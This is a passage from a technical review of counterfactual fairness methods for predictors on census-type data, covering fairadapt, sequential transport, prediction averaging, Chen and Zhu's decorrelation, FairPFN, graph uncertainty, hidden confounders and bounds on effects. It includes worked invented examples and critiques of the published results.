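Other methods use the rank-preserving solution from the start and apply it to one variable at a time, in the order of the causal graph. Plečko and Meinshausen's software fairadapt (2020) does this with quantile regression, which estimates, for example, the number of hours that 60% of similar people fall below. The *sequential transport* method in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* estimates the distributions directly, giving more weight to records similar to the one being adjusted.

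Suppose sex affects schooling, and both affect hours worked. In an invented example, a woman has 13 years of schooling and works 38 hours.

1. Her schooling exceeds that of 70% of women. The man in the same position among men has 14 years, so her counterfactual has 14.
2. Her hours exceed those of 60% of women with 13 years of schooling. Among men with 14 years, the man in that position works 45 hours, so her counterfactual works 45.

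For each variable, the rule is

x′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x | parents) | parents′)

F₀ gives a woman's rank among women whose direct causes have the same values as hers. F₁⁻¹ gives the value at that rank among men whose direct causes match those of her counterfactual. This is Pearl's three-step method with rank in place of the noise.

The modeller has to supply the whole causal graph, including the order of the affected columns. The rule gives the true counterfactual if the graph is right, the variables are continuous, each variable increases with its own independent noise term, and there are enough data to estimate the distributions. To build a fair predictor, a modeller can replace every woman's record with that of her male counterfactual, then train and predict on the altered records, so that a woman and her counterfactual have identical inputs.

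Sequential transport handles categorical variables differently because categories have no natural ranks. It fits a model of occupation among men, for example, calculates the probability of each occupation given the counterfactual's schooling and other direct causes, and draws one at random using those probabilities. The draw does not depend on the woman's own occupation. If a female manager and a female cleaner have the same age, birthplace, marital status and schooling, their male counterparts have the same chance of being managers. The average over many women may still be reasonable, but the result gives little information about either of these two.

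The Adult experiment measured the unfairness of existing predictors but did not try to reduce it, so it does not show how much accuracy would be lost by making them fairer. It used a cleaned sample of only 2,000 records. According to *Adult Dataset*, the code published with the experiment, 54 of the 662 women and 400 of the 1,338 men were high earners. The assumed graph orders the columns as Chiappa and Gillam's does, from sex, age and native country to income.

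The researchers trained one logistic regression with the sex column and one without it. They then changed the women's records in four ways and measured how much the average predicted chance of a high income rose.

| How the women's records changed | Rise, model with sex | Rise, model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Matching on all columns at once | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| fairadapt | 0.24 | 0.20 |
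| Sequential transport | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Matching on all columns at once pairs women's records with men's so that the total change is as small as possible. It uses no causal graph, and in the code it also changes a woman's age and native country, which sex cannot affect. Fairadapt and sequential transport assume the same graph, yet their results for the same predictor differ by 5 percentage points.

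A rough check suggests that the largest figure, sequential transport's 29-point increase, is too high. About 8% of the women and 30% of the men in the sample earned over $50,000. A logistic regression with a sex column reproduces each group's average on its training data, so the average scores should also be near 8% and 30%. Nothing in the assumed graph influences both sex and the other columns, so replacing the women with their male counterfactuals should raise their average score by about 22 points, to the men's average. Sequential transport raises it to roughly 37%. Either the estimates are inaccurate or the graph describes the men's records badly.

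The three methods that change a predictor's inputs agreed more closely on law school data than on Adult. With race as the protected attribute and only two inputs, both numerical, they gave rises of 0.37 to 0.38 for a predictor that used race. In a small simulation where two features were independent within each group, assuming that one caused the other barely changed the counterfactuals, suggesting that an unnecessary arrow in the causal graph does little harm. The methods therefore probably disagreed on Adult partly because it has more columns and some of them are categorical.

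### Averaging the two predictions

Once a counterfactual exists, there is a simpler way to use it. Train an ordinary predictor f on all the columns, including sex, and combine its prediction for the person with its prediction for the counterfactual:

fair prediction = P(woman) × f(record as a woman) + P(man) × f(record as a man)

The weights are the shares of women and men in the population. One record is the person's real one, and the other is the counterfactual. A woman and her male counterfactual have the same pair of records, so they get the same prediction.

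Take the woman who works 40 hours and would have worked 46 as a man. Suppose the predictor is

f = 0.02 × hours + 0.05 × sex − 0.5

so that she scores 0.30 and her counterfactual 0.47. If a third of the population are women, as in Adult, both get ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅔ × 0.47 = 0.41.

The group shares are the right weights if sex is independent of the noise, because then a third of the people with her noise are women and two-thirds are men. If f is accurate, these women have a 30% chance of the outcome and these men have a 47% chance, so the best single prediction for all of them is the weighted average. Weighting the two scores equally would give 0.385, which is just as fair but raises the average squared distance from those two chances from 0.0064 to 0.0072.

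This method needs an accurate counterfactual for every person, and the causal knowledge to compute it. The guarantee also requires that the record determine the noise exactly. Otherwise the woman's counterfactual is uncertain, and changing her record to a man's and back may not recover her original record. The weights also make the score depend on the sample. With the 52% share of women in KDD Census-Income, the same woman would score 0.38 instead of 0.41.

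*CAFP* (2026) also averages predictions, but it uses the predictions from before and after flipping the protected attribute. It would average the woman's 0.30 with the 0.35 score of a man who also works 40 hours.

| Prediction | Woman, 40 hours | Counterfactual: man, 46 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Averaged over an attribute flip | 0.325 | 0.445 | 0.12 |
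| Averaged over the counterfactual, equal weights | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 |
| Averaged over the counterfactual, group shares | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Averaging over the flip removes the 0.05 that the predictor adds directly for men, but not the 0.12 that comes from the 6 extra hours or any effect of sex through marriage, schooling or occupation. It doesn't change a predictor that has no sex column.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) computed both kinds of average with equal weights on simulated data. When the protected attribute affected the outcome only directly, the two averages agreed almost perfectly. When it affected the outcome only through another column, their difference had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over the true counterfactual also gave more accurate predictions than using the noise variables as inputs. Robertson and colleagues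 recommend that others explore this averaging approach.

### Removing the correlation with sex

Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, train their predictor without generating counterfactuals. They alter the data to remove the correlation between the protected attribute and every other column, while keeping the sum of squared changes to those columns as small as possible.

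1. Subtract each column's average, so that every column centres on zero.
2. Summarise the columns by a smaller number of weighted combinations that keep most of the variation.
3. Regress each combination on the protected attribute and subtract the part that the attribute predicts.
4. Convert the combinations back into columns and train any ordinary predictor on them.

If the method keeps every combination and the attribute is sex, it in effect subtracts the women's average from each woman's values and the men's average from each man's. The woman who works 40 hours is 4 above the women's average of 36, and her counterfactual is 4 above the men's average of 42, so both get the value 4. In this simple case, the method gives the same result as Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 predictor.

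The modeller needs no graph of the remaining columns, because the method treats all of them as possibly affected, but it makes much stronger assumptions about their distribution. Chen and Zhu prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair when the protected and unprotected variables are uncorrelated and jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Sex has only two values in the Adult data, so it cannot be normally distributed. Without normality, removing the correlation equalises the averages but may leave other differences. For example, if women's hours vary twice as much as men's, a woman who works 10 hours more than the average woman might, as a man, have worked only 5 hours more than the average man. A rule that flags everyone more than 8 hours above their group's average would then flag her but not her male counterfactual.

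Normality does not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Suppose a column equals the noise for people with a high value of the protected attribute and minus the noise for everyone else. If the attribute and the noise are independent and normal, and the noise has mean zero, the column and the attribute satisfy both conditions. But changing someone's attribute from high to low can change their column value from 4 to −4. The theorem needs equations that rule this out, such as the linear ones Chen and Zhu use as an example. They accept that real data may break their assumptions and rely on experiments to show that the method still works.

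Logistic regressions were trained on 32,561 records from the Adult census dataset and tested on 16,281. The paper's main text gives gender as the protected attribute, while the appendix lists both sex and race. The causal graph has arrows from the protected attribute to the other columns, treated as a block, and from both to income. The variant of the method used on this dataset leaves some columns out of each combination.

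The fairness score is the average change in a person's prediction when a mapping converts their record from one group to the other. AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a random high earner above a random low earner.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUC | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 76.12% | 0.813 | 0.278 |
| Protected attribute removed | 76.04% | 0.804 | 0.234 |
| FairLearning | 75.94% | 0.768 | 0.023 |
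| Older data transformation, four versions | 71.51–75.94% | 0.765–0.768 | 0.023–0.028 |
| Chen and Zhu, attribute averaged out | 76.55% | 0.781 | 0.053 |
| Chen and Zhu, attribute left out | 75.97% | 0.781 | 0.060 |

"Averaged out" means the predictor uses the protected attribute alongside the altered columns, then averages its predictions over the attribute's values, weighted by each group's share. Flipping the attribute makes more sense here than in *CAFP*, because the earlier steps have already tried to remove its effect on the other columns.

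Chen and Zhu emphasise that their predictor was more accurate than the one that used all the columns. But always predicting a low income is right about 76% of the time on the Adult dataset, and none of these models does meaningfully better. With accuracies this close to the baseline, a loss of accuracy would be hard to detect.

AUC makes the comparison clearer. The predictor that uses all columns has an AUC 0.313 above that of random guessing. Chen and Zhu's method keeps about 90% of that advantage and removes about 81% of the measured unfairness, while FairLearning keeps about 86% and removes about 92%. Chen and Zhu say their method strikes the better balance, but the choice depends on how much ranking ability one would give up for a fairer score. They also compared two predictors designed for other causal definitions of fairness. One did about as well as FairLearning, with an AUC of 0.768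 and an average change of 0.027.

### Pre-training on invented worlds

FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Robertson and colleagues pre-trained it to make causally fair predictions from a table of data. The user names the protected column but does not supply a causal graph. Training used about 1.5 million invented causal models and took three days on one graphics card.

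1. Create a random structural causal model in which the protected attribute has two values and no causes.
2. Generate a dataset from it, including an outcome that the attribute may affect.
3. Cut every arrow that leaves the attribute, keep the same noise, and calculate each person's outcome again.
4. Show the transformer the original dataset and train it to predict the recalculated outcomes.

To make a prediction for a real dataset, FairPFN takes in the training records and the new ones together and needs no further training. Robertson and colleagues describe this as approximately averaging over all the causal models it might have encountered, giving more weight to those that fit the data:

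p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here D is the real dataset, x is a person's record, y is the outcome with the attribute's effect removed, and φ is a causal model. The term p(φ) is how often the pre-training procedure produces that model.

FairPFN doesn't need a causal graph, but it still depends on causal assumptions. If two causal models φ fit the data D equally well, p(D | φ) is the same for both, so their relative weight depends on the prior, p(φ). The procedure that generates synthetic causal models determines this prior. The people who wrote it have therefore made the choice that a modeller would otherwise make, and outsiders will find that choice much harder to inspect. FairPFN also has no formal guarantee that its predictions are fair, even if the real world resembles the synthetic models.

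Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets. On 40% of them, no other method was both fairer and more accurate, although some were given the true causal model. FairPFN did worst on small datasets, especially those with fewer than 250 records. When other variables influenced the protected attribute, or when there were several protected attributes, it behaved like an ordinary predictor and left the unfairness in place. A user with a real dataset may have no way to tell when this happens. On the law school data, removing the effect of race also made the predictions correlate more strongly with sex.

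The protected attribute in Adult was race. Robertson and colleagues assumed a causal graph, fitted equations to it with automated software, and used those equations to produce counterfactual records for scoring. They compared FairPFN with an unconstrained predictor, the two averages, a predictor based on noise variables, a method that aims for equal rates between groups, a constant prediction and random guessing. Under five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. Its AUC was close to that of the unconstrained predictor, though the results appear only as points on a chart.

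*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, reports that the effect of race was only 0.03 before any correction, so there was little unfairness to remove. In that version, the predictor based on noise variables was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN on Adult.

Robertson and colleagues measured how far each method's predictions were from the average prediction over factual and counterfactual records, which they regard as a good target. On Adult, FairPFN's predictions differed from this target by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A simpler method, which averages the predictions for each record and a copy with the protected attribute flipped, had the same mean and standard deviation but more outliers (1.49% against 0.60%). By this measure, training FairPFN on 1.5 million invented causal models brought almost no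 benefit over the simpler method.

It is also unclear how large the difference between FairPFN's predictions for a person and for their counterfactual can get. The maximum is under 0.2 according to the main text, but 0.75, with an average of 0.01, according to the caption of a chart in the appendix. If the caption is right, at least one person's predicted chance of a high income would change by 75 percentage points if their race were different.

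### Comparing the Adult results

| | Generated counterfactuals | Sequential transport | Data uncorrelated with the attribute | FairPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | sex | sex | sex, possibly also race | race |
| Causal knowledge needed | which columns sex affects | full graph | none about the other columns | none from the user |
| What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | near-fairness, for one continuous column | the true counterfactual, for continuous columns | fairness, in linear models with normal noise | nothing formal |
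| Compared with | the same predictor without the penalty | attribute flip, fairadapt, matching on all columns | nine other predictors | seven other predictors |
| Accuracy lost | shown only as a curve | not applicable | AUC from 0.813 to 0.781 | little, shown only on a chart |
| Fairness score | average squared change, shown only as a curve | average change of 0.29, no correction | average change from 0.278 to 0.053 | average effect from 0.03 to below 0.01 |

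FairPFN has the lowest final score in the bottom row, but it also had the lowest starting score, 0.03, because that score measured the effect of race. Chen and Zhu's method lowered its score by 0.225, several times more than FairPFN could have.

The scores also have different formulas, so the same predictor can look perfectly fair on one and quite unfair on another. Suppose that becoming a man would raise half of the women's predictions by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2. FairPFN's measure, the average change, would be zero because the rises and falls cancel. Chen and Zhu's measure, the average size of the change, would be 0.2, and Ma and colleagues' measure, the average squared change, would be 0.04.

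Using one formula for every method would make the results easier to compare, but each experiment also produces counterfactuals in its own way. In the sequential transport results, one predictor's score ranged from 0.05 to 0.29 depending on how the counterfactuals were produced, even with the same formula and the same 662 women. That range is about as large as the improvement Chen and Zhu report. The samples also differ, from 2,000 cleaned records to the full dataset of nearly 49,000.

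Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. In Chen and Zhu's table, for logistic regression with their mapping, removing the protected column barely reduces the measured unfairness, while several causal methods reduce it by 80% or more. A different mapping could still change the ranking of the causal methods.

### KDD Census-Income and the Dutch census

Very few such experiments have been run on the other two census datasets, and none of these four methods' inventors used either one. Besides Adult, they used law school records, data on criminal defendants and, in Chen and Zhu's case, crime rates in American communities. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a test on the Dutch census when they repaired its path-specific effects, but they did not aim for full counterfactual fairness.

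Adult is convenient because a researcher can reuse a published causal graph and compare results with earlier papers. The other two datasets would be harder tests. All 11 inputs in the Dutch census are categories, so the guarantees of methods that rely on ranks or continuous columns would not hold. Sequential transport would randomly draw a value for every column that sex affects. A Dutch woman's counterfactual would be a random man of her age group and country of birth, regardless of her own education and family situation.

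High incomes are so rare in KDD Census-Income that a useful experiment on it would have to report AUC or a similar measure, not just accuracy. It would also have to exclude children, because including them would make almost any method look both accurate and fair.

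## How can a gain be measured when the counterfactual is never observed?

A fairness score on Adult compares the prediction for a real person with the prediction for that person's counterfactual. Nobody can observe what a woman's record would be if she were a man, so researchers generate that record with a causal model. The score therefore depends on the causal model as well as the predictor.

### Scoring ten people

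Suppose a predictor gives ten women the invented scores in the table below, and would give their male counterfactuals the scores in the third column. Anyone who scores above 0.5 gets a positive prediction.

| Woman | Her score | Counterfactual's score | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | stays negative |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 | stays negative |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | stays negative |
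| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | stays negative |
| E | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | stays negative |
| F | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 | becomes positive |
| G | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | becomes positive |
| H | 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.25 | becomes positive |
| I | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | becomes negative |
| J | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | stays positive |

Researchers summarise such results in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
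| Average change | 0.125 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring its sign | 0.145 |
| Average squared change | 0.024 |
| Switch rate: share of all predictions that change | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Positive switch rate: share of negative predictions that become positive | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |
| Negative switch rate: share of positive predictions that become negative | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Distance between the two sets of scores | 0.125 |

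The switch rates come from what Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) call a counterfactual confusion matrix, a table that counts people by their real and counterfactual predictions. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports the switch rate as "counterfactual disparity".

Splitting the switch rate in two shows who would gain and who would lose, but the negative rate here is calculated from only two women. On KDD Census-Income, where 2.5% of women have a high income, it would be calculated from a small fraction of the women in the test data. Switch rates also depend on the cut-off, although changing it leaves the scores just as unfair. If the predictor required a score above 0.75, only J's prediction would change, and the negative switch rate would be undefined because none of the women would have a positive prediction to lose.

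The distance in the last row does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which woman. The calculation sorts both sets of scores, pairs them from lowest to highest, and averages the differences. Sorting hides woman I's loss, so the distance is smaller than the average size of the change. If the counterfactuals had the same ten scores as the women but in a different order, the distance would be zero. Kusner and colleagues compared distributions of this kind in their law school experiment, so their charts could not have shown gains and losses that offset each other.

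Ma and colleagues combine accuracy and fairness in one score, accuracy − γ × average squared change, with γ between 0.1 and 1. Squaring shrinks small changes, so for the ten women the penalty is only 0.024 even when γ = 1. A predictor that would change four of their ten decisions would therefore score higher than a perfectly fair one if it were 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a score called "counterfactual flips". The method starts with a person whom the predictor rejects and searches for altered records that it would accept. A second classifier then predicts the person's sex from each altered record. The score is high if the predictor would accept a rejected woman only with records classified as male. This needs no causal model and may well reveal bias, but it measures what she would have to change to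 be accepted rather than estimating what her record would have been had she been a man.

### Scoring a predictor with its own model

The lender's noise-based score from the earlier example gives 0.36 to both the woman who works 40 hours and her counterfactual. If the test uses the lender's own equation for hours, this result is guaranteed, because the equation adds 6 hours for a man and the score uses the same equation to subtract them.

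*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) states the general rule that a fair predictor's actual and counterfactual predictions are identical if the model behind it also generates the counterfactuals. With the alternative equation for men's hours, the counterfactual scores 0.20, so the same predictor on the same data has a measured unfairness of 0.16 instead of zero.

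The Adult experiment by Ma and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because they used generated counterfactuals for both training and scoring. The test can show that the predictor's training penalty stays low for people outside the training data, but not that the generated men resemble the men these women would have been.

Scoring with a separate model removes the guaranteed zero, but a good result then means that two models agree. Grading simpler tests raises the same difficulty. *FairLay-ML* (2024), a tool for debugging unfair software, reports that attribute flips on Adult have a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5% when sex is the protected attribute. Both rates depend on a reference answer, which census data does not provide.

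Researchers usually measure the gain on simulated data, because whoever writes the equations can also calculate every person's true counterfactual. Ma and colleagues simulated 101,570 law students with two different sets of equations and kept 20% of them for testing. Their method beat its rivals by up to about 30% on their combined measure. In one of the two simulations, most rivals' results varied widely over five runs.

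Simulations are useful for exposing methods that fail even when their assumptions hold. Success in a simulation is harder to generalize to real data, because the researchers also choose the amount of noise, which columns are continuous and the structure of the causal graph.

### When the graph changes the verdict

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Davi Valério and colleagues accept that the right causal graph is unknown and ask how much an audit's result varies across plausible graphs. They keep the predictor fixed and repeat the search for a graph.

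1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run a graph-learning algorithm on it. Theirs, called BOSS, tries different orderings of the columns and prefers graphs that fit well with few arrows.
3. Where the data cannot determine which way an arrow points, list every graph that remains possible. Such a set is an equivalence class.
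4. Fit equations to each graph, produce a counterfactual for every person in the test data, and calculate the switch rates.
5. Repeat with new samples, then report the average rates and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

They measure disagreement among the graphs with entropy. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow that appears in all the graphs has an entropy of 0, one that appears in nine out of ten has 0.47, and one that appears in half has 1. The reported figure is the average over all arrows that appear at least once.

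Valério and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute and two other columns, X₁ and X₂. They drew 100 samples and varied the information they gave the algorithm. These are the positive switch rates for a logistic regression that uses only X₁ and X₂.

| What the algorithm was told | Entropy | Average rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
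| The attribute comes before the other columns | 0.37 | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| No arrow from the attribute to X₁ | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow from the attribute to X₂ | 0.83 | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

The second and third rows both give fairly narrow ranges, one around 58% and the other near zero, so at least one must be badly wrong. Each range shows how much the result varies across the permitted graphs. A mistaken rule that excludes the right graph can therefore make the result look more certain.

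The Adult data was split into 39,073 people for training and 9,769 for testing. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model (the last two combine many decision trees). None used the sex column. In the weak setting, the algorithm was given no prior knowledge. In the strong setting, it had to place age, native country, race and sex before all other variables, with no arrows among those four.

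| | Weak prior knowledge | Strong prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn | 10 | 10 |
| Different equivalence classes | 8 | 29, probably a misprint |
| Graphs | 470 | 16 |
| Entropy, all arrows | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Entropy, sex and its descendants | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Verdict | no discrimination, with high uncertainty | unfair to women, with high confidence |

Ten samples cannot produce 29 equivalence classes, and 16 graphs cannot belong to 29 of them. The same number appears in the paper's results for a dataset of criminal defendants, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

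The verdict changes between the weak and strong settings mainly because of one switch rate, the share of men's positive predictions that became negative when the researchers changed men to women. This rate had a wide range in the weak setting. In the strong setting its average rose and its range shrank. The other switch rates had narrow ranges in both settings. "Undecided" would describe the weak-setting result more accurately than "no discrimination", since the average rate was already high for two of the three classifiers.

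The range is probably wide because, without an ordering, the algorithm can draw an arrow from occupation to sex. A man's occupation then stays the same when the model changes his sex. If no arrow leaves sex at all, the rest of his record also stays the same, so any classifier without a sex column must give the same prediction and will look perfectly fair. But nobody's job determines their sex, so the strong setting is more believable.

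Surprisingly, entropy rose when the researchers added this ordering. Valério and colleagues suggest that a rise in uncertainty means the data do not support the new restriction. By that rule, the data would count against the same ordering that produces their confident conclusion. But the ordering is better justified than the rule, because entropy measures disagreement about every arrow, including many that barely affect the predictions.

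The Adult result is based on only ten samples, compared with 100 in the other experiments. If a kind of graph appeared in one sample out of ten on average, ten samples would have a 35% chance of missing it. With 16 graphs, a 95% range is also little more than the lowest and highest values.

The range also leaves out other sources of error. On the data about defendants, the gradient-boosted model's positive switch rate was 28.8%, with a range from 28.8% to 28.8%. That test set had only 1,230 people, so ordinary sampling error alone would be at least 2.5 points in either direction. The equations were also linear, even for categories, which the researchers turned into columns of zeros and ones. Unless someone rounds the results, a married man's counterfactual could be a woman with a value of 0.8 in the "married" column.

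### Fairness under several models at once

An auditor can report a range of estimates, but someone training a model has to choose a single predictor. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) train a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once.

Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose one model adds 6 hours a week when a woman becomes a man, and another adds 7. A woman who works 40 hours must then get the same score as a man who works 46 and a man who works 47. A woman who works 41 must get the same score as men who work 47 and 48. Repeating this step links everyone who works a whole number of hours, so they must all get the same score.

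A small tolerance avoids this. If the lender subtracts 6.5 hours for men, the woman who works 40 hours scores 0.36, and her two possible counterfactuals score 0.35 and 0.37. The predictor is within 0.01 of fairness under both models and still uses people's hours. Russell and colleagues require, for each model,

|f(real record) − f(counterfactual record)| ≤ ε

If the counterfactual is uncertain, the actual and counterfactual predictions must differ by no more than ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training penalizes any difference beyond ε, summed over all people and all causal models. The predictor needs the counterfactuals only during training, so a lender could score new applicants without inferring their noise terms.

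They considered averaging over the models instead, weighted by each one's probability, and rejected it. An averaged prediction could be unfair to someone under every one of them, and a regulator might want a limit on the worst case.

They tested the method on data about law students and defendants, but not on census data. For the law students they used the same two models as Kusner and colleagues, and for the defendants they used two models that differed by a few arrows. In each case they chose the weakest penalty that kept at least 95% of people within the tolerance under both models. Error fell as the tolerance grew, and on the defendants' data the predictors clearly beat a constant prediction even at strict settings.

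An anonymous reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models. The criticism is fair. Repeated graph learning could supply a list for the Adult dataset, but every model on it could share the same mistake.

### Hidden common causes

The candidate models might all make the same mistake of omitting a common cause. Suppose ambition, which the census does not record, leads people to stay in school longer and to work longer hours. A model that omits ambition then overestimates the effect of schooling on hours worked.

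In an invented example, men have one more year of schooling than women and work 6 hours more on average. Half of the women have at least 12 years of schooling. The model estimates that each year beyond the twelfth adds 3 hours of work, but the true figure is 1. To match the average gap of 6 hours, the direct effect of sex in the model must then be 4.5 hours, but the true effect is 5.5.

| Extra hours as a man | Woman with 11 years of schooling or fewer | Woman with 12 years or more |
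|---|---|---|
| According to the model | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| In truth | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The average is right, but both women's counterfactuals are wrong by an hour. A predictor that adds 0.02 to its score per hour of noise would be unfair to each woman by 0.02, in opposite directions. If every year of schooling added the same number of hours, the two errors would cancel for each woman and the counterfactuals would be right. They are wrong here because of the combination of the hidden cause and the bend at 12 years.

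Kilbertus and colleagues measure how much harm such a cause could do. They train a fair predictor with a model whose noise variables are independent. They then let the noise variables correlate by an amount p, refit the equations, produce counterfactuals from the new model, and calculate the average squared change in the predictor's output. Because p cannot be determined from the data, the result is a curve over values of p, and a domain expert has to judge how large a p is plausible.

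The first test used data on law students, with race as the protected attribute, and assumed that a hidden cause affected both college grades and LSAT scores. Unfairness jumped at small values of p, rose slowly between 0.1 and 0.9, and climbed again near 1. The researchers suspect that slight errors in the model caused the jump and numerical problems caused the final climb. The second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. With three noise variables, an algorithm searched for the most harmful combination of correlations, and the unfairness curve had a similar shape.

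In both tests, the fair predictor's unfairness was lower than that of two ordinary predictors at every value of p. This is weaker support than it appears, because unfairness was measured differently for the two kinds of predictor. For the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues calculated how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's on real records, without using any counterfactuals. An ordinary predictor could score badly on that measure just by making better use of permissible information.

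Their hidden causes affect the other columns but not the protected attribute. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for causes that affect both, such as a family background related to both race and income. It derives bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects instead of on counterfactual fairness as a whole.

The number Γ measures the strength of the hidden cause, with 1 meaning there is none. If Γ is 2 and a third of otherwise similar people are women, a hidden trait may be 0.6 to 1.5 times as common among the actual women as it would be if the model set everyone's sex to female. The method finds the largest and smallest effects that a given Γ allows and trains a neural network to keep both close to zero.

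In a simulation with a strong hidden cause, the upper limit on the direct effect was 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.06 for one trained as if there were no hidden causes, and 0.01 for the new method. On data from a survey of American prisoners, the ordinary predictor forecast much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the new method forecast similar sentences for both. Schröder and colleagues say benchmarking on real data is impossible, so the survey result shows what the method does but doesn't establish that its predictions are fair.

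### Bounds on the effect

Even without hidden causes, the data may allow a range of answers. If a married woman had been a man, she might have been married or single. In the earlier invented example, 20% of women and 60% of men are married. Suppose a predictor gives positive predictions at these rates, and that within each group the result depends only on things unrelated to sex and marriage.

| | Women | Men |
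|---|---|---|
| Single | 5% | 10% |
| Married | 30% | 40% |

Let q be the share of married women who would also have been married as men. As men, they would get positive predictions at a rate of

q × 40% + (1 − q) × 10%

The data do not determine q. All the married women might be among the 60% who would marry as men, or none of them might be. Their rate as men would therefore be between 10% and 40%. Their current rate is 30%, so changing their sex would change it by between −20 and +10 percentage points.

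Zero is only one of the possible values, so an auditor cannot conclude that the predictor is fair to married women or that it is unfair to them. Surveying more people would not settle the question, because the range would remain even if the rates in the table were exact. The auditor could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that every married woman would also have married as a man, which gives exactly +10. The audit report should then state that assumption next to the result.

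Unfairness may be easier to establish for other groups. Between 50% and 75% of the single women would have been married had they been men, so the effect for them is between +20 and +27.5 points. The predictor is unfair to them at any value in that range.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) automates this calculation. It divides people into types by how each column would respond to its causes. For marriage and sex there are four types: people who would marry as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or as neither. A linear programme, a standard method for optimising under constraints, then finds the largest and smallest effects that any mix of types could produce while reproducing the observed data exactly. No method can find tighter bounds without assumptions beyond the graph.

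The number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued column has 4 types if it has one two-valued cause, 256 if it has three, and about 18 billion billion if it has six. Wu and colleagues therefore kept seven columns of Adult and reduced each to two values. They used 65,123 records, as Zhang and colleagues had. This equals the 48,842 people in Adult plus the 16,281 in its test file, so their copy probably contains the test file twice.

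They bounded the effect for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status, and tolerated effects of up to 0.1 in either direction.

| Group | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.194 | unfair |
| 1 | −0.131 | 0.109 | undecided |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.289 | unfair |
| 3 | −0.036 | 0.098 | fair within the tolerance |
| 4 | 0.442 | 0.529 | unfair |
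| 5 | −0.073 | 0.198 | undecided |
| 6 | 0.394 | 0.469 | unfair |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.159 | undecided |

Groups 1 and 3 both have bounds on either side of zero, but only group 3's stay within the tolerance. An auditor who insisted on an effect of exactly zero could not clear any of the eight groups. Group 7 would fail that test by 0.001, which is too small to take seriously because the bounds ignore sampling error. An older method gave the same verdicts except for group 0, which it left undecided.

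Hidden common causes can make the bounds useless. When Wu and colleagues simulated data with one, each of their four ranges was exactly 1 wide, for example from −0.455 to 0.545. Knowing only that the counterfactual rate is between 0% and 100% gives the same range. The true effect therefore could not have fallen outside the bounds, although Wu and colleagues count the fact that it always fell inside them as validation. The much narrower bounds for Adult probably depend on assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

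*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also allows for sampling error. Its algorithm draws thousands of causal models that fit the data and reports the range that covers 95% of the resulting effects. This range is usually narrower than the worst-case range, but it depends on how probable each model was assumed to be at the start, and the data cannot fully correct that assumption.

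They tested it on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, rather than on census data. The table shows how a woman's chance of a high-risk score would change if she were a man.

| Previous offences | Current charge | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| Two or fewer | felony | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| More than two | misdemeanour | −0.356 to 0.066 |
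| More than two | felony | −0.408 to −0.020 |

Two of the ranges include zero, and the other two point in opposite directions. An average over all four groups could hide both effects.

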